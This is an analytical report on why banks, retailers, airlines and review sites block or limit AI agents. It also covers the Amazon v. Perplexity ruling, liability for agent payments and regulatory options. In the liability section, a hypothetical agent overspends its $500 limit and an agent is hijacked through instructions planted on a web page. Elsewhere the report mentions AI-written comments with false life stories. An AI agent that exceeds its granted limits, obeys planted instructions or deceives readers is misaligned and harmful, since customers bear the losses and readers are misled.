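Customers have moved large amounts of idle cash before. By 2017, they had put $268 billion into Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund launched in 2013, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. McKinsey has estimated that banks could lose up to $170 billion in profit if they don't adapt to customers' agents, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). McKinsey advises banks on such problems, so it has some interest in a high estimate.

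The earlier worked example shows how this could distort a bank's decision. The blunt gate on instant transfers prevented $28,800 of unrecoverable losses a month and turned away 8,955 legitimate attempts. Suppose 1% of those attempts would have moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4%. About 90 customers would each lose $390 in interest over the following year. Their combined loss of roughly $35,000 would exceed the fraud losses prevented. The bank would keep much of that money, so it would count its customers' loss as a benefit.

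Banks would probably have blocked read-only access too if they cared only about keeping deposits. An agent that can see a balance can tell the customer about a better rate, and the customer can then transfer the money by hand. But many customers won't bother, and banks earn money when they leave their deposits where they are. Banks can also charge for read-only access. JPMorgan introduced fees for financial technology companies that collect its customers' data, according to EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown*.

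A bank worried mainly about theft could let an agent prepare a transfer to the customer's existing savings account at another bank and ask the customer to confirm it in the bank's app, while a bank worried mainly about losing deposits would refuse. Bank of America's work with agent developers on liability rules suggests that it may eventually allow confirmed transfers. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' idle money. If JPMorgan lets that tool move cash but keeps refusing confirmed transfers by outside agents, security will be a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

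Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, though officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable. The regulators' approval gives some support to the security case, but a bank regulator also has reason to worry about a sudden loss of deposits, so it might welcome the blocks for either reason.

### Advertising, upselling and licences

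Amazon's complaint about transparency is reasonable, since Muse gave websites little sign that it was an agent. But Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse, which would stop price checks as well as purchases. An agent that reads forty product pages does almost no harm to a company of Amazon's size, though it skips the advertisements and suggested extras on those pages, as 虎嗅网 points out, and shops earn money from both.

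Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, Slashdot reports. They face similar risks to Amazon, so card fraud alone doesn't explain why Amazon keeps Muse out. These shops aren't necessarily more relaxed about unverified agents, because a partnership may let a shop identify the agent and agree in advance who pays for mistakes. But their agreements do show that a retailer can deal with the risk without a complete block.

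The insurance marketplace Insurify made a similar distinction. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Insurify blocked Muse in September, a few months after launching an app for ChatGPT. Insurify was evidently willing to serve customers through an assistant when it had set up the connection itself.

Payment is both the riskiest step for Shopify and the most profitable. Nearly 75% of its $8.9 billion in revenue in 2024, or about $6.7 billion, came from add-on services, mostly payment processing, Retail TouchPoints reports. Shopify's notice keeps a person involved in payments and also steers developers towards its own checkout. The company has since opened its network of storefronts to agents, which fits a policy of letting agents browse but restricting how they pay. This evidence doesn't show whether reducing risk or protecting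 revenue was the first motive, and it may not matter much, because the rule serves both.

United has been more open about its commercial interest. According to Cross, its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline does not want a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Airlines sell seat upgrades and extra bags during booking, and an agent told to find the cheapest suitable flight may decline them all.

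United's security reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights support a narrower rule. Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026) reports that the airline fears agents could expose personal information or make unintended purchases. Requiring the traveller to confirm the final price would prevent many unintended purchases. United also cites federal rules that require passengers to make certain statements themselves at check-in. Those rules are a good reason to require a person at check-in, but they don't explain why an agent can't book the flight weeks earlier.

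The right to cancel could also hurt honest customers far more than a block would. A traveller whose agent fails at the checkout can book by hand in a few minutes, and in the worked example, blocking a legitimate attempt cost only $2. But if United cancels a $400 ticket the week before departure and the cheapest replacement costs $700, the traveller is $300 worse off even after a full refund. United would do less damage if it refused a suspected agent during the booking and let the traveller finish it.

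Yelp's rule is the one most directly tied to revenue. A licensed agent can read the same reviews as an unlicensed one, and the fee doesn't make either agent safer. OpenAI licensed Yelp's content in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Looks To Be Building Ad Network* (2026), so Yelp would weaken its position by giving the same material to others for free. Yelp can legitimately want payment for an archive that took years to build, but that isn't evidence that reading is dangerous.

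The bank transfer rules therefore fit the harm best, though they also protect income. Amazon's request to be removed from Muse, United's ban on all unauthorised bookings and Yelp's licence requirement go further than the harm seems to justify.

### Limits that still let agents work

Several companies have limited what agents can do without blocking them entirely. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, for example, both prompt the user to approve a purchase. PYMNTS research found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. An agent company has a commercial reason to keep these prompts while customers are nervous, and to drop them once they become annoying.

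In August 2026, Scalable Capital, a German bank with an online investment platform, began letting customers use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse their investments, set up savings plans and place trades. Hong reports that the customer has to approve each trade and that the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A hijacked agent therefore can't send the customer's savings to a thief. It could still recommend a worthless share that the attacker already owns, and a customer who approved the purchase might lose most of what they paid.

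The American broker Robinhood instead limits the size of the loss. It keeps an agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set a firm spending limit and has a button to switch the agent off, XOOMAR reports. A customer who puts $500 in the account and doesn't borrow can lose at most $500. But Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", so the customer may recover none of it. Chan and colleagues warned that protecting users from losses makes them less careful. Robinhood's terms avoid that problem, but they give the broker less reason to catch bad orders.

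Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are opening investments and payments to agents while banks hold back, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* Newer firms can gain customers from agents and probably have fewer low-interest deposits to lose. One company may therefore accept an action that another considers too risky, even if the chance of theft is similar.

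In China, ByteDance restricted its own AI agent because other companies objected. It released a preview of the agent, the Doubao phone assistant, in December 2025. The assistant could read the phone's screen and tap through other companies' apps. Users soon had trouble with WeChat and other apps, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. It then announced limits on using the assistant in banking and payment apps, in some games, and to collect the rewards that apps give to active users.

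The limits on banking and payment apps match the American banks' priorities. Those on rewards apps and games serve different purposes, because a company that pays people for their attention gains nothing by paying a program, and players don't want to compete against software. ByteDance could apply all these limits on the phone, even though the apps' makers would have struggled to distinguish the assistant's taps from its owner's. Enforcing restrictions through the developer is therefore useful, but only while the developer cooperates, and someone running an open-source agent could remove them.

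### Accidental blocks and operators' replies

Some blocks that look deliberate are probably mistakes. Users have reported that Cars.com and Amtrak stopped working with their agents, and The Verge suggested that more companies might be quietly blocking agents. That is possible, but Parvez also lists misidentification as a cause, and a routine update to a bot filter could lock agents out too.

*If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) reports the largest count. Ginzburg's company, Encore AI, sent self-identified agents to the websites of more than 1,500 organisations. By October 23, it had found that 26% of the sites, or at least 390, blocked them. Few companies have publicly explained a block, so the reasons in the table may not be typical.

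Encore also reported that 94% of sites couldn't accept a direct connection from an agent. This is mostly because the sites haven't built one, so it would be wrong to count them as blocking agents. Only 1% let a customer approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw the permission later. Encore sells AI agents, so it has an interest in making websites look unprepared. Its agents read only public pages and never logged in, so the scan didn't cover what happens at a checkout or inside an account.

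Ginzburg objects that blocking agents by name mainly penalises the honest ones, and warns that a blocked agent will finish the task on a competitor's site without the first business ever learning that it lost a customer. Losing customers this way is plausible for hotels and shoe shops, but it matters less for banks, since few people will move their accounts because an agent couldn't log in.

Agent operators have mostly looked for other ways to get access. Meta made agreements with retailers instead of fighting Amazon. It declined to tell Fortune whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks blocked it, and pointed to Poppy instead. Elon Musk, whose company's Grok agent had also run into trouble at Amazon, replied that maybe he should start a competitor.

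Meta supports agents that can go anywhere, but its WhatsApp rules restrict other companies' chatbots. The European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into those rules, AEI reports. Meta's support for open access is therefore no more impartial than Amazon's opposition to it.

### What the blocks can't prove

The companies' choices show which losses they notice and have to pay for, but can't establish which actions should be restricted first. A company has less reason to act on harm to strangers, which may be why publishing is missing from the table. The companies' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because four financial firms announced similar limits in one week, after the same product launch, and may have been following one another.

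None of these companies has published fraud or error rates from before and after its block. A company that blocks every agent also can't learn how often they would have caused harm. Retailers that admit Muse can more easily find out. Suppose customers normally dispute one order in 1,000. If orders from agents were disputed at the same rate, a shop with 10,000 of them would expect about ten disputes, and would see 20 or more less than 1% of the time.

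Even that comparison could mislead, because people who use agents may buy different things from people who don't. A shop could get a better answer by choosing at random which customers' agents are allowed to check out and comparing all the orders from both groups. A bank could try the same with transfers of up to $50 to people the customer has paid before.

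## What courts and regulators can enforce

If an operator gets around a site's block on its AI agent, the site can ask a court to intervene, as Amazon did when Perplexity's agent kept shopping in its store. That lawsuit led to the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and US anti-hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling went against Amazon, largely because of where Perplexity's agent runs.

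### Why Amazon sued Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store.

The central dispute was about identification. A browser normally sends each site a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, which made the agent hard to block. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

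In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) gave both security and commercial reasons for objecting. It said Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that Comet didn't offer to add products to a customer's existing delivery, which has little to do with hacking.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

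On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon would probably win because a customer's permission wasn't Amazon's permission. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its staff spent trying to detect and block Comet. Search Engine Land reports that the order covered password-protected parts of Amazon and told Perplexity to delete the data it had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order until it could rule.

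### How the data path decided the appeal

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the injunction. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the opinion for a panel of three judges. Its reasoning depends on how the Assistant handles a shopping request:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
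2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
5. The browser follows them and sends the next request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers therefore communicated only with the user's computer. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't choose what to do next, while Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant around the store.

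The panel agreed with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system. On these facts, the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity had not entered it. The California law defines access more broadly, but it also concerns the person who gains or causes access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

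The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for torts, which are civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. The result could change if a company exercised more control over its agent.

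Hosted agents such as Muse and Dots are the most obvious untested case, because their requests reach Amazon from the operator's machines. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more legal risk. Amazon might therefore have a stronger anti-hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, even if both agents made the same purchase.

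Meta could reasonably reply that its customer is the one using the cloud computer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He cites the Cablevision case, in which a court similarly decided that customers of a remote video recorder, rather than the company that ran it, made the recordings.

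Until a court decides, the ruling gives operators a reason to run agents on their users' devices, where sites find it hardest to tell agents from customers.

### Earlier cases on shared passwords and scraping

Amazon had relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it had promotional messages sent to their friends. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) takes the case to mean that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

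*Power Ventures* sounds very close to Amazon's situation, but the 2016 court assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. The 2026 panel decided the question of access, which the earlier court had skipped. *Power Ventures* therefore remains a legal risk for operators whose own machines log in with customers' passwords.

Public pages get less protection from the CFAA. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization". LinkedIn still won in the end under contract law. The trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and a $500,000 judgment, as Ropes & Gray recounts.

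A contract binds only someone who has agreed to it. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its contract case against Bright Data, a data-collection company, because Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. A site has a better chance of using contract law against scrapers if it puts valuable material behind a login, but then ordinary readers need accounts too.

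### Amazon's next attempt

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted the store directly, it will undermine the fact that was decisive in the appeal.

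The contract claim has a good chance of surviving the August ruling because the panel said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray also lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) as possible claims. Goldman points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. RMG seems to have given its customers continuing help, including a range of internet addresses that made them harder to block. A court might treat an operator that disguises its agent similarly.

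Amazon's terms also bind its customers, whom it could sue or ban. Suing them would be a clumsy way to control an agent. Goldman worries that if courts enforce every such restriction, people could face serious legal liability for visiting sites whose terms they haven't studied. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said no. As with United's bookings, a more proportionate response would be to refuse the agent's order and let the customer place it by hand.

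Amazon will also need better evidence of harm if it wants another early order. The appeals court called its evidence of lost goodwill weak because the complaint that Comet might choose a worse price or delivery method was rather abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. A company that lets a small random group of agents through and records disputed orders would have more evidence to show a judge.

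### Who pays when an agent overspends

A shop can ask a court to keep an agent out, but the customer may more urgently need to know who bears the loss from a bad payment. Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a bank account and permission to send up to $500, and the agent sends $2,000.

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A customer whose password is stolen is usually liable for no more than $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it. Waiting longer can raise the limit to $500, and customers who leave a fraudulent transfer on their statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after that. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so a customer who writes their PIN on their bank card has the same protection.

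The customer who trusted an agent is in a much worse position. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when a relative or colleague exceeds the limits the consumer set.

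If a court treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Amazon case, the customer arguably made the $2,000 transfer. If it treats the operator as a person the customer gave the password to, the exclusion probably applies. Either way, the customer bears the loss, although they may have a separate claim against the operator. In the formula for a gate's value, the customer's r could be nearly 1 if a thief sent the transfer but zero if the customer's own agent sent it.

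Transfers made by a hijacked agent are harder to classify, and no clear rule settles who started them. The commentary protects customers when a criminal obtains their password by fraud or robbery, but a criminal can hijack an agent by planting instructions on a web page, without needing the password. The customer could argue that the criminal started the transfer, and the bank could argue that the customer's chosen agent did.

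Other rules cover credit cards and generally limit the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. If a cardholder gives an agent the card, the agent may appear to have authority even when it overspends, so the limit may not apply. The cardholder can still dispute charges for goods that never arrive.

Under UK and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. If someone makes an unauthorised payment with a stolen card or password, the customer usually pays at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. The customer can lose the full amount if they acted fraudulently, or if they broke the bank's security terms deliberately or through gross negligence.

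A bank could argue that a customer who gives an agent their password deliberately breaches its terms. But those terms must be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, so a ban on sharing passwords isn't automatically valid. Even if the ban is valid, the bank usually bears the loss if it skipped the two-step check. The bank also has to prove its case, and a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough.

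| What happened | US bank account | UK or EU bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the password | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it quickly | Mostly the bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The customer's agent exceeded its limit | Probably the customer | Unsettled, because it depends on consent and the bank's terms |
| A malicious page hijacked the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled |
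| The customer personally approved the wrong payment | Usually the customer | Usually the customer, unless a scam-refund rule applies |

Under British and European law, a company that starts payments from people's bank accounts as a service generally needs a licence. If a payment made through such a company is unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer promptly and can then recover the money from the company if it was responsible. The customer doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the company made the mistake.

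An agent that types a password into the bank's ordinary website may bypass this arrangement. Regulators could close the gap by stating when an agent's operator needs a payment licence. They could also require the bank to refund a hijacked customer first and then split the loss with the operator. The UK's scam-refund rule, which splits losses between two banks, offers a model, but this approach would work only for operators that can be traced and have money.

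### What governments have told companies to do

Few binding rules apply specifically to AI agents. Most governments rely on older laws or general AI rules, which treat payments, posts and data collection differently.

One of the most direct documents is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, and to identify the points at which a person must approve an action. Its examples of actions that are hard to reverse include payments and the permanent deletion of data. This resembles a ranking by reversibility, but the framework is voluntary and addressed to organisations that deploy agents, so a shop can't use it to make a stranger's agent stop.

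Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write special ones. Those rules make banks responsible for their systems and require them to seek good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026, the FCA began a review of how AI could change retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said the same month that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data.

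In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on securing AI agents, and in February it began a standards initiative for them. The initiative covers security and identity across many kinds of task, but its standards are voluntary. Federal laws that carry penalties, such as the BOTS Act for event tickets, are narrower.

More specific rules apply to publishing. A Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews since October 2024, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. A UK law in force since April 2025 requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The UK's competition regulator can fine companies that break it up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

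The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A hotel review may not count as a matter of public interest, but EU consumer law bans fake reviews. The exception for reviewed text would not have covered the motives or false life stories in the Reddit experiment, even though people approved each comment.

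China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to more people. AI services must mark the content they generate, platforms must check for the marks, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. Readers can learn from a label that a post is AI-generated, but not whether it is true.

Since January 2025, China has required companies to assess how their automated data collection tools affect other online services. The tools must not break into a network or disrupt its normal operation. The EU lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and its data protection law limits the collection of personal data even from public pages. These rules apply whether the collector is an AI agent or a simple script.

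| Measure | Who has to comply | Surface it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Banks | Payments |
| UK and EU payment laws | Banks and licensed payment companies | Payments |
| US BOTS Act | Ticket buyers and resellers | Bookings |
| US fake-review rule | Businesses | Publishing |
| UK fake-review law | Businesses and review sites | Publishing |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and users | Publishing |
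| China's network data rules | Companies that collect data automatically | Scraping |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | Scraping |
| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | All, with payments as an example |

### Finding someone to hold responsible

Payments are the easiest of these actions to regulate. Nearly every bank or card payment passes through a licensed firm that keeps records, has money to pay refunds and could lose its licence. A regulator can order banks to confirm payments to new recipients without having to find out who operates any of the agents. Payments in stablecoins that customers hold in their own wallets are an exception.

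Bookings usually involve an identifiable company, but the company may not need a licence or share the loss. The site can often trace a booking to a name. Airline passengers and driving-test candidates have to prove who they are, but restaurant customers usually don't, so fake names are more useful for hoarding tables than for hoarding driving tests.

For publishing, a regulator can normally identify the platform and the business that benefits, but not the anonymous author. A hotel review is public, but its text doesn't show whether the author stayed there or whether a person approved it. Rules for review sites are therefore easier to apply than rules for reviewers. However, a platform that fears a large fine may delete honest reviews whenever a hotel complains.

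Scraping leaves the least useful evidence. Server logs may show thousands of IP addresses without showing who controlled them or what happened to the copies. The operator may also be in another country. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have together fined Clearview AI more than €90 million for collecting people's photos. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, arguing that the American company had ignored European regulators.

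| Surface | Licensed firm | Easiest party to trace | Evidence after harm | Problem across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Nearly always | The bank or card company | Detailed transaction records | Money can move to countries with weaker refund rights |
| Bookings | Sometimes | The booking site | Names, accounts and cancellations | Resellers can work from abroad |
| Publishing | Rarely | The platform | The post, but often not its author | The author and platform may be in different countries |
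| Scraping | Rarely | An operator that identifies itself | Server logs, but not the hidden copy | A foreign company may ignore fines |

A regulator must also choose whether to write rules for sites, operators or users. Sites are usually the easiest to find, and they can impose checks on every visitor, so it makes sense to require them to confirm new payees and limit unpaid bookings. But requiring every small shop to detect AI agents would demand something even large companies struggle to do.

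Rules for agent operators suit problems that a site can't see. Meta and OpenAI know what their users authorised, so a regulator could require them to keep records of it and to stop an agent when it reaches its spending limit. The regulator could test the companies' products before and after the rule takes effect. Someone running an open-source agent at home would be much harder to inspect, so sites would still need their own limits.

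Rules for users make sense when the user chooses the harm, for example by ordering 500 fake reviews. They work poorly when a traveller's agent misreads a price, because the traveller may have done everything a reasonable person would do, and the threat of a fine wouldn't help them notice the mistake.

### Checking whether companies comply

Legal texts state what companies must do but don't measure how many comply. Court cases, such as those under the BOTS Act, are little better as a measure because they cover only the violations that someone noticed and thought worth pursuing.

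Regulators could learn more by sending test agents through real websites, telling the companies about the tests but not the dates. Suppose a regulator has an agent make 200 small payments to new recipients through randomly chosen banks that must require confirmation. If ten go through without confirmation, the measured failure rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 2% and 9%. The regulator could then fine the banks that failed and repeat the test.

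The same method would work for review sites, with harmless test reviews that the regulator removes immediately. It would work less well for scraping, because a regulator can test whether a site limits bulk copying but can't see most of the copies that scrapers already hold. To find those copies, the regulator would need the power to inspect a company's records, and a company abroad could refuse.
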